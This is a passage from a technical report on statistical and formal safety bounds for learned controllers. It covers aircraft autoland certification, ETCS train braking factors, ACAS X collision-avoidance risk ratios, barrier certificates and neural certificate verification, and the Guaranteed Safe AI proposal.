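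The probability of landing too far to the side is very sensitive to the simulated spread of touchdowns. Suppose an aircraft's outer wheels are 5 m from its own centreline, so that the aircraft may land up to 16 m off the runway's centreline. If the sideways error follows a bell curve centred on zero, its standard deviation must be no more than about 3.3 m to meet the 10⁻⁶ limit. Engineers could estimate that standard deviation to within roughly 15% from 100 landings. If it were really 15% larger, the probability would be about 2×10⁻⁵, twenty times the limit. Engineers also need a physical reason to trust the shape of the curve near 16 m, because that is nearly five standard deviations out and almost certainly none of the 100 landings will be that far off.

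EASA limits how far the simulation may go beyond the flight tests. The tests should reach the full steady wind used in the simulation. If testers cannot find that much wind, EASA may accept four landings at 80% or more of it, provided that the simulation matches those flights and shows adequate margins at the full wind speed. EASA also sets fixed altitude limits based on the elevation of the test airport. Flight tests at 5,000 feet above sea level, combined with simulation, can support approval up to 8,000 feet. Tests at 9,000 feet support approval only up to 10,000 feet, and from 11,000 feet upwards EASA gives no credit for simulation.

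EASA accepts a lower standard of proof when a pilot flies the landing by following guidance on a head-up display. The applicant can demonstrate robustness instead of calculating a probability of 10⁻⁶. If wind is the most critical influence, EASA accepts 80 simulator approaches at the limiting wind, with go-arounds on no more than 20% of them. Even 80 approaches without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 4%.

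#### Replacing the radio signal with a camera

A conventional landing system steers by a few measurements, including the aircraft's deviation from the guidance path, height and airspeed. Engineers can choose test points that cover the extremes of each. They could test a learned controller that takes the same inputs with the same wind models and programme of flights. But a colour camera with a million pixels delivers three million numbers per frame, and no test programme can cover their combinations.

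It is also harder to assume that small changes in a network's input will cause only small changes in its output. When the crosswind rises by one knot, a conventional system's touchdown point moves only slightly, so engineers can use four landings at 80% of the wind limit to infer something about landings at 100%. A network's output can change sharply between two images that look alike to a person. Developers would have to show that this does not happen near the runway before they could make similar inferences about untested conditions.

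The simulator is probably the biggest obstacle. Wind and guidance errors have published models that engineers can compare with measurements. A simulated picture of a runway has to be right in every feature that the network uses, and its developers may not know which features those are. Filming the last minute of each of 100 test landings at ten images a second produces 60,000 images, but perhaps from only ten runways and a few dozen lighting conditions. EASA's closest precedent is in simulator tests of head-up displays, where an applicant may propose a fog model and EASA must approve each one.

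### Train braking under ETCS

On lines with the European Train Control System (ETCS), an onboard computer repeatedly calculates how much distance the train needs to stop. If the driver brakes too late, the computer applies the emergency brake. The calculation itself is deterministic. As ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a guide from the EU's railway agency, explains, the statistical margin goes into one of its inputs, the deceleration that the computer may count on:

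a_safe = a_nominal × K_dry × [K_wet + M(1 − K_wet)].

Here a_nominal is the deceleration with every brake working under reference conditions. K_dry allows for weak or failed brakes on dry rails, K_wet allows for slippery rails, and M adjusts the wet-rail reduction. The computer then adds or subtracts the effect of the gradient.

K_dry depends on what ERA calls a "confidence level", the probability that a single emergency braking on dry rails achieves at least a_nominal × K_dry. This level corresponds to 1−ε, with one emergency braking as the horizon, and not to the confidence 1−δ in a bound estimated from data. The company that runs the track chooses the level, and the train operator supplies the K_dry for it. ERA's example for a 300 km/h train uses 99.9999999%, or ε = 10⁻⁹, and its example for a three-coach train at 160 km/h uses ε = 10⁻⁸.

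ERA warns against confusing this confidence level with the tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the ETCS equipment on the train. The hazard rate covers a computer that fails to command the brakes when it should, while the confidence level covers brakes that receive the command but slow the train less than the computer assumed. The two figures have different units, and a safety case needs both.

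#### Computing the dry-rail factor

In *Computation of the safe emergency braking deceleration for trains operated by ETCS/ERTMS*, a paper from the French railway SNCF, Meyer, Chavagnat and Bourgeteau (2011) first allocated a safety target, then used Monte Carlo simulation to find a deceleration that meets it. The European standards committee CEN now has a standard for this calculation, EN 17997, *Railway applications* (January 2025).

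Engineers first map the braking system to see how many brake units each component affects. They give each component a probability of failure and a distribution for smaller deviations, such as a pad with less friction than usual. The program then draws one random combination of failures and deviations. Leaving out faults in which the motors keep pulling, the train's braking force as a share of its nominal value is

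K_i = Σ α_j β_j,

where α_j is the share of the force that normally comes from brake unit j, and β_j is the fraction of its own force that the unit delivers in this draw. After a very large number of draws, K_dry is the value that all but a fraction ε of them reach. EN 17997 includes an annex on how the answer depends on the number of draws, which matters when ε is 10⁻⁹.

Suppose, for example, that a train has eight equal brake units and each fails independently in one braking out of a thousand. The probability that four or more fail is about 7×10⁻¹¹, and the probability that three or more fail is 5.6×10⁻⁸. For ε = 10⁻⁹ the computer may therefore calculate with five working units out of eight, so K_dry is 0.625. For ε = 10⁻⁷ it may calculate with six, so K_dry is 0.75.

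K_dry drops to 0.375 if the train also has a control unit that fails in one braking out of a million and disables four of the brakes when it does. The probability that this unit and at least one of the other four brakes both fail is about 4×10⁻⁹, which is more than 10⁻⁹. The shared unit is a thousand times more reliable than any of the brakes, yet it reduces the deceleration the computer can assume by two-fifths. The standard therefore calls for a map of the system as well as failure rates.

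#### Wet rails

There is no corresponding probability for wet rails. According to ERA, engineers can model the spread of braking performance on dry rails fairly easily, but wet rails are still extremely difficult to model. K_wet therefore comes from the track tests that manufacturers already run to qualify a train's wheel slide protection, which works like a car's anti-lock brakes. The tests use a standard level of reduced grip. The track company can set M to 0, which applies the whole reduction, or raise it towards 1 where its rails offer more grip than that level.

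In ERA's high-speed example, M is 0, K_wet is 0.893 and K_dry is about 0.8, depending on the speed. If the nominal deceleration were a constant 1.2 m/s², the computer would use only 0.86 m/s². On level track, the stopping distance from 300 km/h, measured after the brakes take full effect, would rise from about 2,900 m to 4,050 m.

The 10⁻⁹ applies only to the condition of the brakes. If leaves or ice reduce the grip below the level in the tests, the train can run past its stopping point even though every brake works. The confidence level does not include an estimate of how often that happens, and the wet-rail factor is a separate number with no probability attached. A safety case for a learned controller could also use a separate factor for a disturbance that nobody can model well, but it would have to state the resulting condition next to the bound.

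The method also applies only to trains of fixed or predefined composition, whose factors engineers can calculate in advance. For a freight train whose composition changes from day to day, staff enter an overall measure of braking power and the computer converts it into a deceleration. The designers validated this conversion against braking distances measured in a large programme of track tests that UIC, the international railway union, ran with many types of train. ERA notes that the reliability of the resulting curve is not quantified. When ERA runs both methods on the same three-coach train, the distance from the first instruction to brake to the stopping point is 2,107 m with the calculated factors and 2,464 m with the conversion.

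Engineers are still adjusting the curves to match real trains more closely. At a workshop, Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) presented changes made for this purpose in the latest ETCS specifications, along with further proposals.

#### A learned function in the braking chain

EN 17997 counts only random failures and deviations. It excludes systematic failures and refers software faults to EN 50126-2. If a learned controller distributed the braking force between the wheels, K_dry would therefore not include its wrong decisions. Adding a failure rate for each car would not be enough to include them, because copies of one network share their mistakes, much as the control unit in the example disables four brakes at once.

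A learned controller that reads wheel speeds and brake pressures would still have few inputs, and track tests could still check the simulator. But the controller's response between the tested values would need separate evidence. In a conventional brake, a pad with 1% less friction produces about 1% less force, but a neural network reacting to that change may not behave as predictably.

An obstacle-detection camera affects a different part of the calculation. ETCS receives the location of the stopping point from trackside equipment, so the braking curve starts from a known target, whereas an obstacle detector has to find the target itself. If it reports an obstacle 200 metres too late, the train loses 200 metres of braking distance, however reliable its brakes are. K_dry still describes how well the train stops after the brake command, but the safety case needs a second distribution for when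 the command comes. Brake tests provide no evidence about how the detector performs in glare or rain.

### Collision avoidance in the air

Large airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. RTCA, the US standards body for avionics, accepted a successor called ACAS X on 20 September 2018, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) records. ACAS X is closer to a learned controller than an automatic landing system or a train brake is, because a computer calculated its advice in advance instead of people writing it by hand. The aircraft looks up the advice in a table.

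TCAS relies on a deterministic model of how an encounter will develop. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, an article on the work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reports that in radar recordings pilots do not always respond as the model assumes. The designers of ACAS X optimised its advice against a cost function that penalises dangerous outcomes and unnecessary alerts. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) describe in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* how they first optimised the system for safety and fewer alerts, then tuned it to suit normal flight operations.

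#### From radar tracks to a risk ratio

Mid-air collisions are too rare to count, so engineers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They can then simulate each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, puts the probability that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision below 0.1.

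The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) used in a study of TCAS encounters with several aircraft at once:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine out of ten, after counting any that its own advice causes.

Both probabilities come from simulated encounters. Engineers generate these from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they come close to each other. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *em overview*, the models of crewed aircraft are Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another, and the laboratory fitted them to radar and other tracking data. One widely used model is based on nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States, according to *Collision Risk and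 Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022). To test a revision of TCAS, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) created 500,000 encounters and ran them with different combinations of equipment and pilot response.

No single model covers the whole airspace. The model in Kochenderfer (2008) covers encounters in which both aircraft carry transponders and air traffic control would probably have intervened beforehand. Lincoln Laboratory built separate models for intruders without a transponder and for pairs of aircraft flying under visual flight rules.

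*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that near mid-air collisions were 17% to 54% less probable with ACAS X than with TCAS on large sets of simulated encounters. These percentages are improvements over an older system, not risk ratios. If TCAS had a risk ratio of 0.1 on the same encounters, ACAS X would have one between 0.046 and 0.083. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis, uses a risk ratio of 0.005, calculated from probabilities of 3.01×10⁻³ without the system and 1.50×10⁻⁵ with it. The 0.005 figure is for an experimental variant that also tells aircraft to change speed, so it does not apply to the system that RTCA accepted.

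To convert a risk ratio into a bound per flight hour, an engineer also needs the rate of near mid-air collisions without the system. If that rate were one per million flight hours, a risk ratio of 0.1 and a 0.1 probability that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision would give 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour. An advantage of the ratio is that it stays the same if the encounter model doubles the true frequency of every kind of encounter.

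The ratio depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose it is 0.02 when the other aircraft flies steadily and 0.5 when it turns at the last moment. If late turns account for 5% of the near mid-air collisions that would happen without the system, the overall ratio is 0.044. If they account for 20%, it is 0.116. Designers who tune and evaluate a system on the same encounter model may overstate its safety, so it helps to keep some independent encounters for the final test.

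#### Neural networks that imitate the tables

The ACAS X tables are too large to store easily on certified avionics hardware. As Werner explains, researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in much less memory. These networks are not the system that RTCA accepted, so a risk ratio measured with the tables doesn't automatically apply to them. Proofs about the networks don't apply to the tables either.

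Compressing the table into a network loses information. Suppose a table has 100 million entries and the network gives the same advice for 99.9% of them. The other 100,000 may barely change the risk ratio if they are all cases in which the aircraft are far apart, but they could change it a lot if they include cases in which the network advises a descent when a climb would avoid a collision. Engineers therefore have to run the encounters again with the network in place to measure the risk ratio.

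The network's inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance between the aircraft and their climb rates, so a computer can compare the network with the table at every entry. Werner describes a hybrid called Safety Net, which saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data are correct. A simple way to do this would be to store the 100,000 exceptions separately and check them before using the network. This would correct the advice at the table's entries but not between them, where a table follows a known interpolation rule and a network may not.

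#### A camera instead of a transponder

An encounter model is incomplete for a system that uses learned perception. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) trained networks to detect other aircraft in camera images and tested them as part of a simulated collision avoidance system. The test used 1,000 encounters in which both aircraft flew straight and would have had a near mid-air collision if neither had reacted. The risk ratio for that set is therefore the share of encounters that still ended in a near mid-air collision.

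One study compared ordinary training with training that penalised detection errors more heavily when they raised the risk of a collision. The risk-based penalty made the system slightly safer. In one encounter, the network with ordinary training led to a near mid-air collision, while the networks trained with the risk-based penalty detected the intruder early enough to avoid it.

A perfect result in 1,000 such encounters would show only that the risk ratio is below about 0.003 at 95% confidence, and only for straight flight in simulated images. More encounters would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not make the images more realistic. Radar tracks record where aircraft flew, but not whether an intruder was in front of bright cloud or dark forest, or whether the sun was behind it. To use an existing encounter model for a camera, engineers would have to add those conditions, estimate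 how often each occurs with each kind of encounter, and check the simulated images against ones taken in flight.

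## Proofs from a stochastic model of the closed loop

The probabilities for automatic landing, ETCS braking and collision avoidance all come from simulation, which can only sample the gusts and failures included in a model. If engineers can write the model as equations, they can prove a bound that covers every run the model can produce. The bound needs no confidence level, but it depends entirely on the equations and on the assumed distribution of the disturbance.

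The main tool is a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose expected change along the closed loop bounds the probability of leaving the safe set. Engineers check this function one state at a time, without computing the distribution of whole trajectories.

### Deriving the bound

Let x₀ be the starting state. A function B is a barrier certificate for the closed loop if

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x,
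- B(x) ≥ 1 for every state outside the safe set,
- from every state x inside the safe set, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x).

The expectation is over the disturbance w, with the controller's command already inserted in the equations.

To get from these conditions to a probability, imagine a very large number of runs from x₀, and freeze each run at the first state it reaches outside the safe set. The average of B over all the runs starts at B(x₀). Runs that are still inside can't raise this average, and frozen runs leave it unchanged, so after any number of steps it is at most B(x₀). Let p be the fraction of runs that have frozen by then. Each of them contributes at least 1 to the average and every other run at least 0, so the average is at least p. Therefore

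P(the loop ever leaves the safe set) ≤ B(x₀).

This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which also applies to gambling. Someone who starts with £1, plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100.

With bell-curve gusts, which are certain to push the state out of a bounded safe set eventually, these conditions can only give a bound of 1 or more. Engineers therefore relax the third condition and let the expected value of B rise by up to c per step. The average over the imagined runs is then at most B(x₀) + cT after T steps, which gives

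P(the loop leaves the safe set within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT.

c must be at least as large as the expected rise at every state in the safe set. A single state with a large rise therefore weakens the bound for all T steps, even if the loop rarely reaches it.

Kushner worked out finite-time bounds of this kind in the 1960s. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007) built a method of safety verification on Ville's inequality in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the later refinements in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*. Several concern the probability that the loop reaches a goal before it leaves the safe set. These suit a taxiing aircraft, whose exposure ends at its stand, and their bounds have no term that grows with T. Cao and colleagues point out that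 the probability of reaching the goal first can be well above zero even when the state would certainly leave the safe set if the loop ran forever.

### One system, five certificates

Take a system with a single state, such as a scaled distance from the centreline. At each step the controller halves the distance and a gust adds to it:

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + w(k),

where w follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1, the run starts at x = 0 and the horizon is 100 steps.

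The obvious certificate is B(x) = x², which is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. After one step its expected value is 0.25x² + 0.01, a change of 0.01 − 0.75x². This change is largest at x = 0, so c = 0.01. The bound is 0 + 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

Now take B(x) = exp(30(x² − 1)). It also equals 1 at the edge of the safe set and exceeds 1 outside. A standard Gaussian integral gives its expected value after one step as e⁻³⁰ × 1.58 exp(18.75x²), so the expected rise is

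e⁻³⁰ × [1.58 exp(18.75x²) − exp(30x²)].

This too is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.58 e⁻³⁰, or about 5.4×10⁻¹⁴. B(0) is 9.4×10⁻¹⁴, and the bound over 100 steps is about 5.5×10⁻¹².

| Certificate B(x) | Largest expected rise per step, c | Bound over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 3.6×10⁻⁴ | 0.036 |
| x⁸ | 5.1×10⁻⁶ | 5.1×10⁻⁴ |
| exp(30(x² − 1)) | 5.4×10⁻¹⁴ | 5.5×10⁻¹² |
| exp(35(x² − 1)) | 1.6×10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6×10⁻¹³ |

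All five bounds are correct for the same controller in the same gusts. The quadratic gives a loose bound because ordinary jitter around the centre adds to it, even though there is almost no danger there. Halfway to the edge, the quadratic is already 0.25, whereas the exponential with factor 30 is 1.7×10⁻¹⁰. A larger factor helps only up to a point, because at 37.5 the expected value near the edge rises by almost 1 per step and the bound is useless again.

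Whether the bound can meet the sector targets therefore depends on the form of the certificate. Over an hour of 36,000 steps, the exponential certificate with factor 30 gives a bound of 2.0×10⁻⁹, twice aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, and the one with factor 35 gives 5.6×10⁻¹¹, well below the limit. The quadratic certificate gives 360, which is useless as a bound because a probability cannot exceed 1. An engineer who tried only polynomials might conclude that this very safe controller could not meet the target.

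Even the better certificates are loose. In this simple case, the true probability can be estimated from the bell curve, and over 100 steps it is at most about 4.7×10⁻¹⁶. The bound with factor 30 is about 12,000 times higher. The method that Mestres and colleagues use to extend a one-step guarantee gives a much looser bound. It assumes that every step starts from the most dangerous state, x = 1, from which the next step leaves the set with probability 2.9×10⁻⁷, so the bound over 100 steps is 2.9×10⁻⁵. The barrier gives a tighter bound because it accounts for how unlikely the state is to get near the edge. It also relies on the thin tails of the bell curve, so the bound would no longer hold if rare, much larger gusts could occur.

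### Training a neural certificate

A person can guess a certificate for a system with one state and a linear controller, but a computer has to search for one for an aircraft with several states and a neural network in the loop. Older methods search for a polynomial certificate by solving a convex optimisation problem, which computers do reliably, but they work only if the equations of the closed loop are also polynomial. A neural controller usually isn't polynomial, so researchers now often use a second neural network as the certificate.

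Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*. It starts from a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. A learner program trains the certificate network V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V breaks one of the conditions. A verifier program then tries to prove that V meets the conditions at every state. If the proof fails, the verifier returns the states that caused the failure as counterexamples, and the learner trains again.

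Researchers in this field usually use a certificate V that is scaled differently from B. V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/ε outside the safe set. Multiplying V by ε gives it the same scale as B, so the probability of failure is again at most ε.

The learner can change the controller as well as the certificate, so the proof applies to the adjusted controller, not the one the supplier originally trained. A supplier that has to keep its controller fixed may find no certificate. That doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because there may be a certificate that the search can't find, just as a search over polynomials couldn't find the exponential.

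### Checking every state

Training a certificate on samples is not enough; a verifier must also check the states between them. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) tested certificates trained only on samples, and in every case study at least one randomly drawn state violated one of the certificate's conditions.

One way to do this is with a grid. A Lipschitz constant is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the verifier knows one for the whole closed loop, a check at the centre of a grid cell, with some margin to spare, covers the rest of the cell. Badings and colleagues require at each centre x̃ that

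E[V(next state from x̃)] < V_low − τK.

Here V_low is a lower limit on V throughout the cell, τ measures the size of the cell, and K is an upper limit on how fast the next value of V can change with the current state. K is the Lipschitz constant of the certificate, times that of the vehicle's equations, times one plus that of the controller. A controller that reacts abruptly therefore needs a finer grid. The verifier also divides the range of the disturbance into cells to get an upper limit on the expectation.

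When a cell fails this test, the verifier checks whether the cell's centre violates a condition. If it does, the certificate is wrong and the learner has to change it. Otherwise, the margin was too small, so the verifier splits the cell and tests the smaller cells.

Higher target probabilities require a finer grid. V must rise from 1 at the start to 1/ε outside the safe set, so for ε = 10⁻⁶ and a distance of 1 between the two, its Lipschitz constant is at least about a million. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. For ε = 10⁻⁹, V would have to reach a billion, but its logarithm only 20.7. In one of their numerical examples, with a target probability of 99.99%, using the logarithm allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. With four state variables, that means about 13 million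 times fewer cells. The exponential certificate in the worked example has the same structure, because its logarithm is a parabola.

Their other improvement is a tighter upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network in reasonable time. For a tiny example network, the older formula gives 10 and theirs gives 4, which happens to be the exact value. With both improvements, Badings and colleagues verified probabilities as high as 99.9999% on benchmark models. That corresponds to an ε of 10⁻⁶ per run, the figure EASA accepts for most kinds of off-target automatic landing.

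The proof assumes that the disturbance is bounded, so an engineer who models gusts as Gaussian has to truncate the distribution and add the probability of exceeding the cut-off to the failure probability. A cut-off at five standard deviations omits a probability of 5.7×10⁻⁷ per step, or about 2% over an hour of 36,000 steps. To keep the omitted probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the cut-off has to be at about 7.6 standard deviations, and the certificate has to hold for gusts that large.

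#### Bound propagation

A verifier can pass a whole cell through the network layer by layer instead of relying on one constant for the entire network. If a neuron computes tanh(2x − y), and x and y both lie between 0 and 0.1, its input lies between −0.1 and 0.2 and its output between about −0.10 and 0.20. Repeating this for every neuron gives limits on the network's output that hold throughout the cell. Simple intervals don't record which neurons rise and fall together, so the limits are wider than necessary. Linear bound propagation keeps more of this information by enclosing each output between two linear functions of the input.

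*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses the linear version and compares its method with dReal, a solver that reasons about the exact nonlinear formulas. On one benchmark, a certificate with two layers of 64 neurons took the method 1.7 seconds and dReal 635 seconds. A certificate with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took the method 145 seconds, and dReal timed out. Network size alone predicted running time poorly, as another certificate with two layers of 64 neurons needed three million regions and 36 minutes.

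These systems have no random disturbance, so the results include no probability. The results show that the size of the certificate network is no longer the main obstacle. The number of state variables remains one because the regions have to fill the whole state space.

Kong and colleagues combine training and checking. They divide the state space into cells, compute bounds on each condition in every cell, and use the worst violations as the training loss. When the loss reaches zero, the proof is complete and no separate verifier has to run. They split cells where a condition still fails and merge neighbouring cells that pass by a wide margin. Their models run in continuous time, so the certificate's expected rate of change replaces its expected change per step.

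In each case below, they set out to prove that the system has at least a 0.95 probability of reaching the goal without leaving the safe set, and they succeeded. The certificates have two hidden layers, with 64 neurons each in the first three cases and 64 and 16 in the others. Geometric Brownian motion is a standard test system whose noise grows with the state.

| System | State variables | Controller | Cells | Computing time |
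|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 8 hidden neurons, trained with the certificate | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | Linear, trained with the certificate | 68,502 | 3.9 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 64 hidden neurons, trained with the certificate | 167,411 | 22.8 hours |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | Linear, given in advance | 61,228 | 1.2 hours |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Linear, given in advance | 342,208 | 31.7 hours |

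The XV-15 case is the closest to certification practice. The model's states are airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt, and the controller takes the aircraft from near-hover towards forward flight. A certified probability of 0.95 allows one transition in twenty to fail, which is 50,000 times the 10⁻⁶ limit for automatic landing. The controller is probably much safer than that, since every simulated run reached the goal. 0.95 was the target chosen for the experiment, so the results do not show the highest probability the method could prove. But Kong and colleagues train the certificate rather than its logarithm, so a target of 1 − 10⁻⁹ would need a function that reaches a billion.

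Going from four state variables to five multiplied the computing time by 27. If adding a sixth did the same, the computation would take about 36 days. A simple model of a taxiing aircraft has five variables: sideways distance, heading, speed, yaw rate and nosewheel angle. For ten variables, Kong and colleagues switch to a certificate that they check only at sampled states, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

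In their tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that, for systems without random disturbances, the choice of method depends mainly on the number of state variables and whether the dynamics have a closed form, meaning equations one can write down. They recommend learned certificates for systems with many variables, but note that a certificate isn't necessarily efficient to check. A controller that reads camera images also makes the dynamics hard to write down, because nobody has equations for how a wet taxiway looks from every position.

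If the supplier later rounds the network's weights to 8-bit numbers for the aircraft's computer, it has to rerun the check on the rounded network or include the rounding error as an extra disturbance. Wear and weather can also change the vehicle's behaviour. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) deals with checking this type of certificate while the system is running.

### Dividing the state space into cells

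Engineers can also replace the closed loop with a finite model, which doesn't require a smooth certificate. They divide the safe set into cells and treat everything outside as one more cell. For each pair of cells, they compute the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first to the second in one step, over all the states in the first. If a neural network controls the vehicle, they use bound propagation to find the range of commands the network can give within a cell. The result is a Markov model with interval probabilities.

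A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes probabilities on finite models, can then work out the worst case. Let pᵢ(k) be the highest probability of leaving the safe set within k steps from cell i. It starts at pᵢ(0) = 0 and follows the rule

pᵢ(k+1) = max [Tᵢ,out + Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(k)].

Here Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from cell i to cell j, Tᵢ,out is the probability of leaving the set, and the maximum is over all choices of these probabilities that lie within their intervals and sum to 1. After T rounds, the value for the starting cell bounds the violation probability.

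In *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) use the same kind of cells for a barrier B, which has a constant value bᵢ in each cell. They use linear programming to jointly choose these values and a constant command for each cell that minimise the barrier bound. The resulting controller is a lookup table, not a neural network, but it could serve as a fallback for one.

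With the same controller, cells and intervals, the model checker's bound is never higher than the barrier's, because pᵢ(k) never exceeds bᵢ + kc. This is true at k = 0, where pᵢ is zero, and each further round can add at most c. The barrier needs one function that works for every step, while the model checker computes a new one at each step. *Unifying Safety Approaches for Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) treats both methods as approximations of the same dynamic programming calculation.

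#### Cost and tightness

Both methods become more accurate with smaller cells, sometimes abruptly. For a linear system with two state variables, Mazouz and colleagues certified a safety probability of 0.70 over 50 steps with 81 cells and 0.98 with 100. Using 400 cells took eight times as long as 100 and still gave 0.98. When they added an obstacle in the middle of the safe set, 100 cells gave 0.96, which bounds the probability of failure at 4%. This bound is fairly tight, at about three times the rate observed in simulation, where 6 of 500 runs (1.2%) hit the obstacle.

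The method becomes slow with four state variables. For a wheeled robot, 1,800 cells gave a guaranteed probability of 0.82 of staying in the safe set, and 2,400 gave 0.95, after 66 minutes of computing. The guarantee covers only half a second of driving, because it spans 50 steps of a hundredth of a second each. The expected rise is 0.0006 per step, and at that rate the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 1 after about 16 seconds.

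The worked example shows how much the cells reduce accuracy. With cells 0.1 wide, the interval model's bound must cover the case where the state is at the outer edge of its cell at every step. This can push the next state outwards by up to 0.05, and over many steps by up to 0.1 in total, as if the safe set ended at 0.9. By a rough estimate, that could raise the computed probability to about a thousand times the true one. Cells 0.01 wide would reduce the factor to about two, far lower than for any of the five barriers. But the finer grid has 200 cells along its one axis, and the same spacing with five state variables would need 3.2×10¹¹ cells.

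The barrier's bound is easier to extend to long horizons. Once engineers have B and c, they can extend it from a minute to an hour with one multiplication, whereas the model checker has to repeat its calculation for every step. That is still manageable with 2,400 cells, because the model has about 5.8 million intervals and 36,000 rounds over all of them take about 2×10¹¹ elementary operations. For the same number of cells, the linear program that Mazouz and colleagues solve has some 17 million variables.

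Numerical precision needs care in both methods. Linear-programming solvers commonly accept a solution that misses a constraint by about 10⁻⁶, which makes no difference to a claim of 0.95. But a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires an expected rise of no more than about 2.8×10⁻¹⁴ per step, far smaller than that error, so the supplier would have to recompute the final certificate in exact or safely rounded arithmetic.

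A safety case could combine the two approaches. A smooth certificate can cover a long horizon with little computation if its form suits the system, and an interval model can give a tighter bound for a manoeuvre that involves only two or three state variables. In the work described here, neither approach has yet produced a bound near 10⁻⁹ for a neural controller with a realistic vehicle model.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

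Some AI safety researchers want to extend this kind of argument far beyond vehicles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of high-stakes AI systems provide a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification as far as the world model is correct.

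A barrier certificate for a taxiing aircraft fits this scheme. The world model consists of the equations of motion and the distribution of w. The specification is that the probability of the aircraft leaving the taxiway within T steps is at most ε. The verifier is the program that checks the grid, and the certificate B is the core of the proof.

These proofs are attractive for certification because finding a proof and checking it are separate tasks. The learner that trains B can be large and opaque, because a mistake in training only produces a certificate that fails the check. An assessor has to trust the checker, but it can be a small conventional program, and aviation already has a procedure for qualifying software tools whose results applicants rely on. A proof also doesn't depend on reading requirements from a network's weights.

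The main objection concerns the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that for most serious AI risks nobody has the detailed rules and data that a useful proof would need. The objection is weaker for an aircraft on a taxiway than for an AI system that persuades people or designs molecules, because engineers have good equations for tyres and wind and can test them. It applies fully to camera images. Supporters reply that a world model can be made cautious by using ranges instead of exact values, as in the interval models above. Wider ranges make the model more credible but also raise the bound, which leaves less margin to the target.

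The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to try the idea in practice, with Dalrymple as programme director. The first programme thesis centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems. The programme's stated aim was to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The plan had separate strands for the mathematical tools, the machine learning that would use them, and applications.

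The second programme thesis puts less weight than the first on building a specialised gatekeeper and more on tools that help people and general-purpose AI systems write models and specifications and check proofs about them. For an aircraft or train supplier, such tools could make a certificate easier to write and audit. They would not by themselves reduce the number of cells a proof needs when the vehicle has five or more state variables.

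## Statistical bounds from sampled runs

Checking every state becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, and it requires equations for everything in the loop. Engineers can avoid both limits by simulating complete runs, with gusts, sensor noise and starting states drawn at random, and counting how many leave the safe set. The number of runs needed depends on ε and δ, not on the number of state variables or the size of the network. However, the resulting bound holds only with confidence 1−δ.

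### Counting violations

If a run leaves the safe set with probability ε, then N independent runs all stay inside with probability (1−ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Engineers who see no violation can therefore claim ε with confidence 1−δ if

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, this gives about 30,000 runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the number to only 69,000. But N grows in proportion to 1/ε, so ε = 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence requires three billion runs. If each run takes a second to compute, 30,000 runs take about eight hours on one processor, and three billion take 95 years.

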